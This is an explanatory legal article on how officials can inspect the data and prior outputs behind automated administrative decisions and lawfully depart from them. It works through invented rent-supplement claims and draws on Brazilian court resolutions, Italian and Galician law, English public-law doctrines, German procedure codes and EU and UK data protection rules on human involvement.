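# Reviewing the Data and Earlier Outputs Behind an Automated Administrative Decision, and Departing From Them

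## What it means to review a computed outcome without being bound by it

Public bodies use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how much to pay, which applications need closer review and what to write in the decision letter. An official often still signs the decision. In several legal systems, this official must now be able to inspect the data and computed results behind the outcome, and must be free to decide differently when the case requires it.

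An *automated decision system* is software that makes an administrative decision or computes something that contributes to one. An administrative decision is one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system can fall under the Canadian rules even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as it gives the officer an assessment, score, summary or recommendation. The guide excludes plain calculations and criteria fixed by law, such as a minimum age of 18.

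### One claim, from the records to the letter

In an invented example, Joan Tully, who works in a school canteen, applies in March for a rent supplement. Under the scheme's rules, a tenant whose income averaged less than 1,500 a month over the last three months gets the supplement. The office can also pay a tenant above that limit who would probably lose their home if refused.

The system first collects Tully's reported pay from the tax authority: 1,380 for December, 1,380 for January and 2,760 for February. It then takes the names of everyone at her address from the population register. These are the *input data*, the facts about a person or case that the system used, with their sources and dates. Tully also attached a letter in which her landlord threatens eviction, but the system has no field for it, so the letter doesn't affect the later steps.

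The system computes an average of 1,840 from the pay records, which is over the limit. It then computes a fraud risk score of 71 out of 100, and the office treats anything above 60 as high. Twenty-five of the 71 points come from a two-year-old flag, raised when a data-matching run found Tully's brother registered at her address. An official investigated at the time, established that the brother had moved out, and closed the matter, but nobody removed the flag. The system recommends refusing the claim and referring Tully to the investigations team, and it drafts the letter.

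An *output* is anything the system produces, such as an amount, score, flag, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft decision. A *prior output* is one that the system computed before the official's decision, either earlier in the same case or in a previous one, and that is used in that decision. The old flag is a prior output, and so are the average and the score, because the recommendation is based on them.

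The file now reaches the *reviewing official*, the person who examines the data and outputs and has legal authority to decide the case. The official notices that February's pay is exactly twice January's, calls the school, and learns that its payroll office sent the February file twice. Tully's real average is 1,380. The official also opens the old flag, reads the note that closed it, and calculates that the score would be 46 without the flag. Tully gets her supplement, and the decision letter gives the amount, the income figure used to calculate it, and the reason the office corrected that figure.

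That is a *departure*, or override, which is a decision by the reviewing official that differs from the output. It involved no *discretion*, which is a legal power to choose between outcomes, because once Tully's income was settled at 1,380, the rules required one outcome. If the February figure had been genuine, for instance because of back pay, the official would have had to read the landlord's letter and use discretion to decide whether to apply the hardship power. An official who refused simply because the system recommended refusal would have been *fettering* that discretion, which means unlawfully treating a policy, instruction or output as if it settled a matter that the official must decide.

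Another official, with forty files to clear by Friday, might have seen the 71 and clicked "confirm". *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computed output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It is hard to spot in a single file, so auditors also look at the *departure rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the official departs from the output. Twelve departures in 400 reviewed claims is a rate of 3%. For an individual case, lawyers ask whether there was *meaningful human involvement*, the legal test for whether a person had real influence on a decision, which distinguishes such a decision from a solely automated one. Checking for automation bias or meaningful human involvement requires an *audit trail*, the time-stamped record of the data, system version, outputs, human actions and reasons behind a decision.

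### The Brazilian rules

The principle is stated most clearly in rules for courts. Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça) supervises the administration of the country's judiciary, except for the Supreme Federal Court. Article 17 of its *Resolução Nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) required AI systems in the courts to protect the autonomy of "internal users", meaning judges, court staff and others working for the judiciary who develop or use such a system. The systems had to add to what these users could do without restricting it. Users also had to be able to review both the proposed decision and the data used to produce it, without being bound by the proposal in any way.

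The preamble to that resolution cites CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019), which the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in December 2018. Under the charter's fifth principle, justice professionals should be able to review decisions and the data used to produce a result at any time, and should "continue not to be necessarily bound by it" in the light of the particular case. The Brazilian article omits both "necessarily" and the reference to the particular case. The European wording is arguably the better guide for a benefits office, because an official who departs from outputs without a reason based on the case will end up treating similar claimants differently.

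Article 46 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) revoked Resolution 332 when the new resolution took effect, 120 days after publication, or about July 2025. Courts had twelve months from publication to make existing systems comply, and that period has ended.

Article 32 of the new resolution replaces Article 17 and adds requirements. The review must be detailed and cover both the generated content and the data. Users must have access to the premises and method the AI used. The result still does not bind users, and they must now be able to make corrections or adjustments. The system may never restrict or replace their final authority. Article 34 adds that court software must allow the competent judge to modify any AI product, where applicable.

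Both additions fill gaps. Someone who sees a system's inputs and outputs may still not know how the inputs led to the outputs. And an official who can disagree with a result, but can't correct what it was based on, leaves the mistake in place for next time. If Tully's official awards the supplement while the duplicate February payment stays in the record, the next monthly run may well recommend stopping the supplement.

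Article 10 prohibits Brazilian courts from developing or using tools that rule out human review of the proposed results, or that make the user absolutely dependent on a result with no possibility of changing or reviewing it. If a tool starts to do either during use, the court must discontinue it and record the reasons. Because the article refers to users who are "absolutely" dependent, its wording probably doesn't cover a tool that lets them change a result only after going through six screens and getting a supervisor's signature.

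Article 32 also has a weakness: the resolution does not define "premises" or "method", and elsewhere it calls for explainability only where technically possible. The method is easy enough to show for a risk score built from fifteen weighted factors. It is much less clear what a judge would need to see when a large language model has drafted a ruling. A sensible minimum would be the documents the model used and the instructions it received.

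Article 1 confines these rules to the judiciary, so a benefits official could not rely on them even in Brazil. Unlike a judge, who is independent, an official works in a hierarchy and has to follow lawful instructions. Applied to administration, "non-binding" can only mean that the computed result does not bind the official. The statute still binds the official, as does lawful policy, within limits that vary from one power to another.

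Rules written for administrations also leave the decision to a person. *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) traces this principle in Italian law to judgment 8472/2019 of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The court made the public official responsible for checking an automated decision and then validating or refuting it, and called the principle "non-exclusivity". Article 14 of Law 132/2025 has since put it into statute, providing that AI may only support administrative work and that the person keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the measure. In Spain, Galicia's Law 2/2025 (BOE, 2025) provides that an action supported by AI is not an administrative decision until the holder of the competent office validates it.

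A requirement only to validate asks little of an official, who could validate Tully's refusal with one click without opening anything. Article 6 of the Galician law requires more, because the administration must be able to give understandable reasons that cover the criteria and the data, which is hard to do without examining them. The Italian court's wording is still more useful to someone designing a review, because nobody can refute a result without something to check it against.

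### Three demands, and how a review fails without them

The principle requires that the official can see the data, can see the earlier outputs and how the system reached them, and is free to decide differently. Tully's claim goes wrong in a different way depending on which of these is missing.

Suppose the official's screen shows an average income of 1,840 but not the three monthly figures behind it. The official can see that the old flag is closed and has full power to reject the recommendation, so can drop the fraud referral. But the refusal looks correct, because 1,840 is over the limit. The official could then help Tully only through the hardship power, so she might receive as a concession what she was entitled to by right, or she might receive nothing. The mistake is in simple averaging. Under the Government of Canada's guide, a program that did only that might count as plain calculation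 and fall outside the directive, but a reviewing official still needs to check the averaging.

Suppose the official can see the data but not the earlier outputs, or sees those outputs only as bare results. After correcting the income, the official still has a score of 71 and cannot learn that 25 of the points come from a closed matter. The official has the power to depart from the score but has to guess whether to use it. A cautious official holds back the payment until the investigators have looked at the case, which may take weeks. A bolder one ignores the score, which is right for Tully but would be wrong for the next claimant, whose 71 rests on forged payslips.

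Italy's data protection authority set conditions for using AI against tax fraud. Galetta and D'Ancona report that the tax administration must check the quality of the data and the logic of the processing. Qualified staff must also assess the overall position of each taxpayer the system selects before calling that taxpayer in.

The last failure, and the most frustrating for the official, is finding an error without being able to correct the outcome. The official can see the duplicate payment and the note closing the flag, but the software accepts only the recommended outcome, or a standing instruction requires every case scoring above 60 to go to the investigators. In other cases, the person reviewing the file has no authority to decide it and can only pass it on. Less visible obstacles also discourage departures. If agreeing takes one click but departing requires a two-page justification,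 or if a manager counts departures as mistakes, officials will seldom depart from the recommendation even when they are formally allowed to.

### Review, appeal and explanation

Review in this sense comes before the decision, and the office owes it to every claimant, even those who don't ask. An appeal comes afterwards and depends on the person affected, so claimants who never appeal are left with the system's errors. To appeal, Tully would have to notice that the income figure in the refusal letter was wrong, find out how to challenge it, and pay her full rent in the meantime.

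In another 2019 judgment, no. 2270, the Council of State accepted full automation for standardised procedures that rest on verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. Galetta and D'Ancona quote the court as acknowledging that a judge may then have to carry out, "for the first time on a 'human' level", assessments that a machine had made. Someone waiting on a rent supplement could therefore have to wait until the case reached court for a person to check the figures.

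The affected person also has a right to an explanation. In judgment 8472, the Council of State described this as a right to "decipher" the algorithm's logic. It held that the administration must make the algorithm's workings comprehensible to ordinary citizens and also hand over the source code. Article 7 of the Galician law requires systems that can provide simple information about the data sources, factors and logic behind a result, and enough information for people harmed by the result to question it. The CEPEJ charter adds a right to know whether AI has already processed the case and a right to object so that a court hears the case directly.

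Brazil's rules give people inside the courts more information about AI use than they give the parties. Under Article 33 of the 2025 resolution from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, courts must tell outside users that they use AI and that its proposals are advisory and non-binding. The judge who signs a ruling decides whether its text mentions AI, although the court's internal system must log the use. A litigant may therefore know that the court uses AI without learning from the ruling that AI helped write it.

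Neither an explanation nor a complaint about the system changes an outcome by itself. Even if the office clearly explained that it had put her income at 1,840 and that an old flag had raised her score, Tully would still have no supplement. Article 12 of the Galician law, in the BOE text, gives people a right to complain about how an AI system works, separate from appeals and court actions. If Tully complained that the payroll feed counts duplicate files twice, she might spare the next claimant the same error, but she would have to appeal to get her own refusal reversed.

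## Establishing how far the official may depart

An official who doubts a computed outcome needs legal power to decide differently. The statute or regulation behind the decision determines how much discretion the official has. Some provisions fix the outcome once the facts are established, while others provide that an authority "may" pay, which leaves the choice to the authority. The official should therefore read the provision before working through the file.

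### Entitlements and discretionary powers

Until 1966, British taxpayers had a right to claim an investment allowance for industrial equipment. The Industrial Development Act 1966 replaced the allowance with grants that the Board of Trade "may" make. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid held in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, that a company could meet every condition in the Act and still have no right to a grant.

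Lawyers call a power *bound* when the rules prescribe one outcome for each set of facts. The official can correct factual and legal errors but can't invent an exception. The rent supplement in Joan Tully's case combines a bound power, the income test, with a discretionary one, the hardship power.

Another invented claimant, Peter Osei, has reported pay of 1,450, 1,490 and 1,620. The system computes an average of 1,520, which is 20 over the limit, and recommends refusal. The official finds that all three figures match the payslips, but the last includes 90 that Osei's employer reimbursed him for train fares. The scheme's regulations exclude reimbursed expenses from income, and whoever configured the system forgot that exclusion. Without the 90, his average is 1,490 and he is entitled to the supplement. The official has corrected a legal error and has no further choice to make.

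If the 90 were overtime pay, the average would stay at 1,520 and the official would have to refuse the ordinary supplement. Osei might be worse off than many tenants below the limit, but the official has no power to change the limit.

The official would then turn to the hardship power. Osei owes two months' rent, and his landlord has written that he must leave by the end of April. The official would first judge whether Osei would probably lose his home, and then choose whether to pay. It could be lawful for one official to pay because Osei starts a better job in May, and for another to refuse because his rent is so high that the supplement would only delay the eviction by a few weeks.

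The system's recommendation at the income test stage is a calculation, which the official can check and find right or wrong. The recommendation is no help at the hardship stage, because the system did not assess whether Osei would lose his home.

### Fettering: when a policy or score settles too much

An authority may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, but the Board refused grants for single items that cost less than £25. Lord Reid saw nothing wrong with this policy. He said that an authority that has dealt with a multitude of similar applications will almost certainly have a policy precise enough to call a rule. It may apply the rule if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it doesn't have to hold an oral hearing.

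A cut-off score works much like the £25 limit. Tully's office may treat scores above 60 as high risk, as long as someone reads what claimants send in and can act on it. If no official opens the attachments, the office will ignore her landlord's letter without anyone having decided to.

A policy with no exceptions is much harder to defend. Garden Court Chambers' *Universal credit policy on deductions for court fines unlawful* (2021) describes the *Blundell* case, brought by four people who owed court fines and received universal credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. The regulations allowed the department to deduct "any sum" within set limits, but its policy was to take the maximum, subject to a cap of 30% of the standard allowance. Its guidance did not provide for reducing deductions because of hardship. Mr Justice Kerr held that the department had fettered its discretion.

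The department had argued that the claimants could ask the magistrates' court for easier payment terms. Kerr answered that the person responsible for the power must consider the individual case, and that it was no defence that someone else could "un-fetter" the decision. He limited this point to the case before him, but it is still a warning to any office that runs a rigid system and relies on appeals to correct it.

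Software can impose a rigid policy that nobody wrote down. In January 2025, in a case brought by a claimant named Roberts, the High Court ruled against a scheme for deducting rent debts from universal credit. Garden Court North's *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025) explains that the scheme was unlawful because it unfairly prevented claimants from making representations before the deduction. The Guardian's *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* reports that, according to Roberts's lawyers, the department had no explicit policy of excluding claimants, but its computer program directed officials to approve landlords' requests automatically.

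The department has since revised its guidance. According to the judgment in *R (Shakoor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the new text makes clear that officials have discretion, which appears to address the criticisms in *Roberts*. Guidance that omits this point can be unlawful for that reason alone. Local Government Lawyer's *Benefit claimant wins High Court challenge over DWP policy approach* reports a 2022 case about deductions for utility bills, in which the judge found that omissions in the department's guidance gave officials "a misleading picture of the true legal position".

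An official may still have the power to make an exception even if the screen has no "depart" button and the manual doesn't mention exceptions. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm has no discretion of its own. The danger is that using one reduces the discretion that the legislature expects people to exercise.

### Delegation: who has made the decision

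When the law gives a decision to a particular person, that person can't hand it to someone else without authority. In the 1970 case of *Lavender*, a minister did this without any formal transfer. A company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because, in practice, the agriculture minister had decided the matter.

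An office that refuses every claim with a score above 60 would be in much the same position, with the score in place of the second minister. A decision-maker may lawfully take advice. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, cites *Lavender* for the distinction between taking advice and having somebody else dictate the result.

English law lets civil servants take many decisions in a minister's name under the *Carltona* doctrine, which comes from a 1943 case. Sales warns against assuming that the doctrine also covers automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows an authority to "delegate" to software. Sales thinks this may not matter much where an active human decision-maker uses the system as an aid. If nobody takes part in individual cases, the public body first has to ask whether it has the legal power to decide them that way.

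A signature doesn't prove that an official took an active part in the decision. Sales suggests that using a system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. These are a judge's views in a lecture, so they don't bind a court, but an office can use them as a standard.

American judges have faced a similar question in sentencing. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2022) discusses *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a computed risk score but not to treat it as the determinative factor. Judges also had to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence. A reviewing official can apply the same test by removing the score from the draft reasons and checking whether the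 remaining reasons support the decision.

### Relevant and irrelevant considerations

A decision-maker must consider everything that the statute expressly or impliedly makes relevant, and must ignore what it rules out. The decision-maker may choose whether to consider other matters, and generally decides how much weight to give each relevant matter.

A computed score complicates this because it already has considerations built into it. An official who relied on Tully's score would also be relying, perhaps unknowingly, on the closed inquiry into her brother's address. The score leaves out her landlord's letter, which is directly relevant to hardship.

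Even an accurate score can be irrelevant to a particular decision. The office uses the fraud score to choose claims for investigation, so a high score is not evidence that a tenant can survive an eviction. Sales says an official may make a legal error by, for example, taking an output out of context and using it for a decision it was not meant to support.

It is harder to say how the law should treat factors that predict an outcome without causing it. Williams cites marketing research which found that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. Suppose, though it is unlikely, that a public decision depended on how someone had voted. A system might make better predictions by counting purchases of HP Sauce, but few people would accept those purchases as a reason for the decision. Williams concludes that the law on relevance will have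 to become considerably more sophisticated to handle such cases.

Sales thinks courts should examine whether the official considered how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision and how accurately the system performs in live use. They should also ask how important factors outside the system are, and how uncertain the causal link between the inputs and the prediction is. A single official can't measure accuracy in live use, so the authority would have to measure it and pass on the results. This raises the question of how much the authority has a duty to find out.

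### The duty to inquire

Under the *Tameside* duty, a public authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for its decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the dispute behind this duty. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of carrying out an agreed plan to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time, particularly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He ordered the council to carry out the plan.

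Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

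In Tully's case, the right question is what she earned in each of the three months. An official who only asks whether 1,840 is above 1,500 has asked the wrong question. An official who notices the doubled February figure and doesn't ask why has probably failed to take a reasonable step, since one phone call would settle it.

The duty has limits. Huq cites the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, in which the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. The court applies the *Wednesbury* standard, English law's test for irrational decisions. Even if more inquiry would have been sensible, it steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. In *Balajigari* (2019), however, the Court of Appeal said that the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The hardship power would therefore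 usually call for more inquiry than the income test.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's reliability and suitability for the task, as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. This matters because the UK GDPR's specific safeguards for solely automated decisions do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the *Tameside* duty as a possible basis for challenging an authority's failure to collect systemic information.

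Tully's office might begin such an inquiry by asking what the fraud score was designed to predict. It would then ask how many past claims scoring above 60 turned out to be fraudulent, and whether closed flags still add points. The office could answer these questions once and give the answers to every official who sees the score.

The *Bridges* case offers some support for Huq's argument, though it rests on a different duty. Williams describes how South Wales Police used facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist. In the deployments that the court considered, the system generated 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. An officer reviewed the sex and ethnicity of the people who triggered the alerts and saw no sign of bias. But the police had deleted the data of everyone who passed the camera without triggering an alert, and didn't know which faces the manufacturer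 had used to train the software.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their statutory duty to have due regard to equality because they had not satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had withheld details for commercial reasons, but that did not release the police from their duty. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert, but this did not satisfy the duty either. The court noted that people also make mistakes, and that the police still had not informed themselves about possible bias.

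*Bridges* therefore doesn't establish that the common-law duty in *Tameside* extends to the system. But it shows that judges can review what an authority knew about its software, and that having a person check each result may not make up for lacking that knowledge.

### Whether courts should review AI-assisted decisions more strictly

Paul Craig, a leading administrative law scholar, wants a more demanding duty to inquire where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq reports that Craig doubts the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can suffice. He reasons that if an authority relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

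Some recent case law fits Huq's view that the present duty can expand. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses an immigration detention case which suggests that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry for certain detention decisions than lawyers had thought.

The disagreement would matter most for an authority that had made some inquiries, but not many. Suppose the supplier of the fraud score had given Tully's office a two-page summary in which it claimed 90% accuracy without explaining how this was measured. Under the present standard, a court might accept that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with this. On Craig's approach, the court could ask whether the summary really was enough. Courts could adopt Huq's approach without changing the test, but it may leave thin inquiries like this one unchallenged.

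### Proving that officials relied too much on the system

Automation bias is not itself a ground for challenging a decision in court, but Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, match it to existing grounds. An official who follows a prompt and overlooks other factors may have failed to take account of relevant considerations. An official who uses an output out of context may have considered something irrelevant or made an error of fact. Following the prompt without reflection could fetter the official's discretion, for which they cite *Lavender*. An official who over-relies on the prompt, and so never becomes sufficiently acquainted with the facts, may breach the *Tameside* duty.

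They were describing arguments that lawyers could make, and noted that the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. The law may also change. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decision-making in the public sector.

A court could decide some claims without examining automation bias. If Tully's refusal letter didn't mention the threatened eviction, she could argue that the office had ignored a relevant consideration, whatever the reason. It would be much harder to show that officials refused every claim with a high score because they had stopped thinking for themselves. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence for that to come mostly from data on patterns of decisions. Claimants can't count on the government to collect such data in enough detail or to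 make it public.

### The German line between bound and discretionary decisions

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz), in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automated means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when courts leave it room to make its own evaluation in applying a standard, as in marking an examination.

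If this Act governed the rent supplement, legislation could allow a system to apply the income test without an official. A person would have to exercise the hardship power, because it gives the office a choice. Italy's Council of State made a similar distinction in its judgment no. 2270.

A bound decision can still be wrong if the system does not account for an important fact. Section 24 of the German Act therefore requires an authority that uses automated means to consider facts supplied by the person concerned that are relevant to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. If Tully wrote that the school had reported her February pay twice, the office would have to consider this and correct the income figure, but her letter would not give the official any discretion.

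German social benefits have their own procedural code, Book X of the Social Code, which sets a different test. Section 31a allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It doesn't mention discretion, although the need to exercise it is an obvious reason to involve an official. The section also includes a duty to consider individual facts that the automated procedure would miss.

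These provisions barely address the common arrangement in which software recommends a decision and an official signs it. Such a decision falls under the general rules on discretion, not the specific limits on full automation. German courts treat it as a legal error when an official does not exercise discretion at all, so an official who simply adopted a recommendation on hardship could face the same problem as in England.

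### Treating like cases alike

Officials who are free to depart may treat similar cases differently. If one official pays Osei and another refuses a tenant in the same position, that tenant has good reason to complain. Sales points out that in fields such as immigration and social welfare, no person could check a new decision against all the earlier ones, whereas an automated system can apply the same rules every time. People also decide on a whim, sometimes without realising it.

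English law gives weight to this concern. The Supreme Court has held that, in some circumstances, a person has a right to have an application decided under the authority's adopted policy. It has also described equal treatment as generally desirable, but not as a legal principle that a claimant can enforce on its own. Consistency is therefore a reason to follow a policy, but it does not make the policy absolute. In an older case that Sales quotes, the court held that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

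Judges have struck this balance differently. Williams puts the House of Lords approach of 1970 in the middle of a range. In some cases courts have given policy a smaller role, while in others, such as the immigration case *EK (Ivory Coast)* in 2014, they have let officials apply it fairly automatically. Courts have accepted English councils' use of computed allocations for disability support, partly because the result was only a starting point.

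A system that takes more facts into account can tailor its results, which might seem to remove the conflict. Sales sees real promise in this. Williams is more doubtful, and contrasts such predictions with the use of the cancer drug vemurafenib, which works only for patients whose cancer has a particular mutation. Doctors test each patient for the mutation before offering the drug. A public body predicting how a person will behave often has no such test, so even a detailed prediction may only describe people who resemble the claimant.

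To keep decisions consistent while allowing exceptions, the law lets officials apply a policy in ordinary cases but requires them to listen to anyone who raises something it doesn't cover. Suppose the office's guidance says that officials should use the hardship power only when the landlord has served a formal eviction notice, which is a sensible way to get reliable proof. But Osei is a lodger, and under the law in this example his landlord can make him leave without a formal notice. He could never meet the condition, however real the danger of losing his home. The official can accept the landlord's letter instead, because it serves the same purpose.

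The next lodger with a similar letter should get the same treatment. If many lodgers apply, the office should amend its guidance so that they don't have to rely on an official noticing the problem. Sympathy for a claimant who was polite on the phone is a poor reason to depart, because it has nothing to do with the purpose of the power.

Departures can also hurt claimants. An official with discretion may have good grounds to refuse payment even when the published policy and the system both favour it. Sales notes that fairness may then require the authority to let the claimant make representations before it departs from the policy.

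## Meeting the written rules on human involvement

An official can have full legal power to depart from an output and still play too small a part in the decision to satisfy data protection law. In the EU and the UK, whether the claimant gets extra safeguards under that law depends on whether the decision was *solely automated*. The EU's AI Act and Canada's federal directive instead impose duties on offices that use certain systems, even when an official makes the decision.

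### Article 22 of the EU GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, breaks Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies to the decision on Joan Tully's rent supplement depends on whether that decision rested solely on automated processing.

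An office may decide by software alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office will usually need a law, because it has no contract with claimants and someone who can't pay the rent is hardly free to refuse consent. That law must contain suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, those affected have at least the right to have a person intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

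The EU's data protection authorities explained what "solely" automated means in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes the main passages in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies computed profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

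A reviewer can influence a decision without disagreeing with the system. Suppose the extra 90 in Peter Osei's pay was overtime. One official compares the payslips with the pay records, checks whether the regulations exclude any of the money, and refuses the ordinary supplement. That official took part in the decision, even though the system had also recommended refusal. Another official might send an identical refusal letter after only clicking "confirm" on the same file, without having taken part in the decision.

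The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 for violating Article 22. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

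In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The timing of the review matters just as much in a benefits office. If a monthly run stops Tully's payments and an official opens the file a week later, no human took part in the decision to stop them.

### When the score is already the decision

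A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 7 December 2023 suggests that Article 22 can apply even when an official signs each letter. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA answered that its customers made the actual decisions.

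The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo quotes the ruling. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have owed anyone an explanation if producing the score had not counted as a decision.

Suppose a national fraud agency computes Tully's score of 71 and sends it to the rent office. If the rent office refuses nearly every claim that scores above 60, the agency may have made an automated decision about her, even though it never saw her claim form and a rent official signed the refusal.

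The Court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on a finding by the German court that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An office can calculate the equivalent figure. If it received 200 claims with high scores and refused 196 of them, it followed the score 98% of the time. If officials found forged payslips in all 196 files, the score merely led them to evidence that would have justified refusal anyway, but the office would need records to show that.

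SCHUFA concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. When the same office computes the score and decides the claim, the ordinary test already covers the whole process, and the office must show that its official had real influence on the result.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A defines the terms, Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D allows the government to make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

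The new articles permit much more automation. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. An office may now make a significant decision by software alone if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets them make representations, ask for human intervention, and contest the result.

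Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses special category data, such as information about health. The office then needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Hardship claims often come with a doctor's letter, so these conditions could easily apply to a rent office.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on what that means. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria, which a reader can turn into questions about a file:

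1. Did the official assess and review the decision at a point where this could affect the outcome?
2. Was the official able to influence the outcome?
3. Did the official have the discretion and authority to alter the decision?
4. Did the official have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks?
5. Did the official take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision?

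The official who rang Tully's school can answer yes to most of these questions. The answer to the fourth depends on what the office taught its staff about the fraud score. An official who clicks "confirm" without opening anything would have to answer no to the first and fifth, however much authority the job carries.

"Discretion" in the third criterion is better read broadly, as the official's freedom to reach an independent conclusion about the facts and the law. If the ICO meant the word in its administrative law sense, nobody could be meaningfully involved in a bound decision such as the income test.

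The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person and says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. An office that checks 40 of its 400 claims has therefore made 360 solely automated decisions. The UK permits this, but the office must give those 360 claimants the safeguards.

The person must also step in before the organisation applies the decision and while a change is still possible. Peripheral work doesn't count as involvement, so neither the engineer who designed the system nor a clerk who only typed in Tully's details was involved in her case. The office should keep a record of how the official was involved in the decision. It must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, because reviewers find profiles hard to explain or challenge.

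The guidance is still a draft. Its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and on 13 November the regulator still described its products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). It also plans a statutory code of practice, according to Linkomies in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. The five criteria may therefore change, and a court could read Article 22A differently. For now, the criteria are the most detailed account of how the regulator is likely to judge a review.

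### Time, training and pressure

The Spanish and Dutch regulators have looked more closely at the conditions in which reviewers work. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, begins with the reviewer's authority, using the example of a prisoner applying for parole. A judge decides with the help of a report that includes a computed risk of reoffending. A prison officer carries out the judge's decision but can't change it or the prediction, so the officer's presence adds no human involvement in the legal sense.

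The reviewer also needs the training to evaluate both the decision and the system, and enough independence to apply that training. An organisation can undermine that independence by limiting how many results a reviewer may dispute, or by making reviewers worse off for disputing them. Staff may also be reluctant to question a system on which their organisation has spent heavily.

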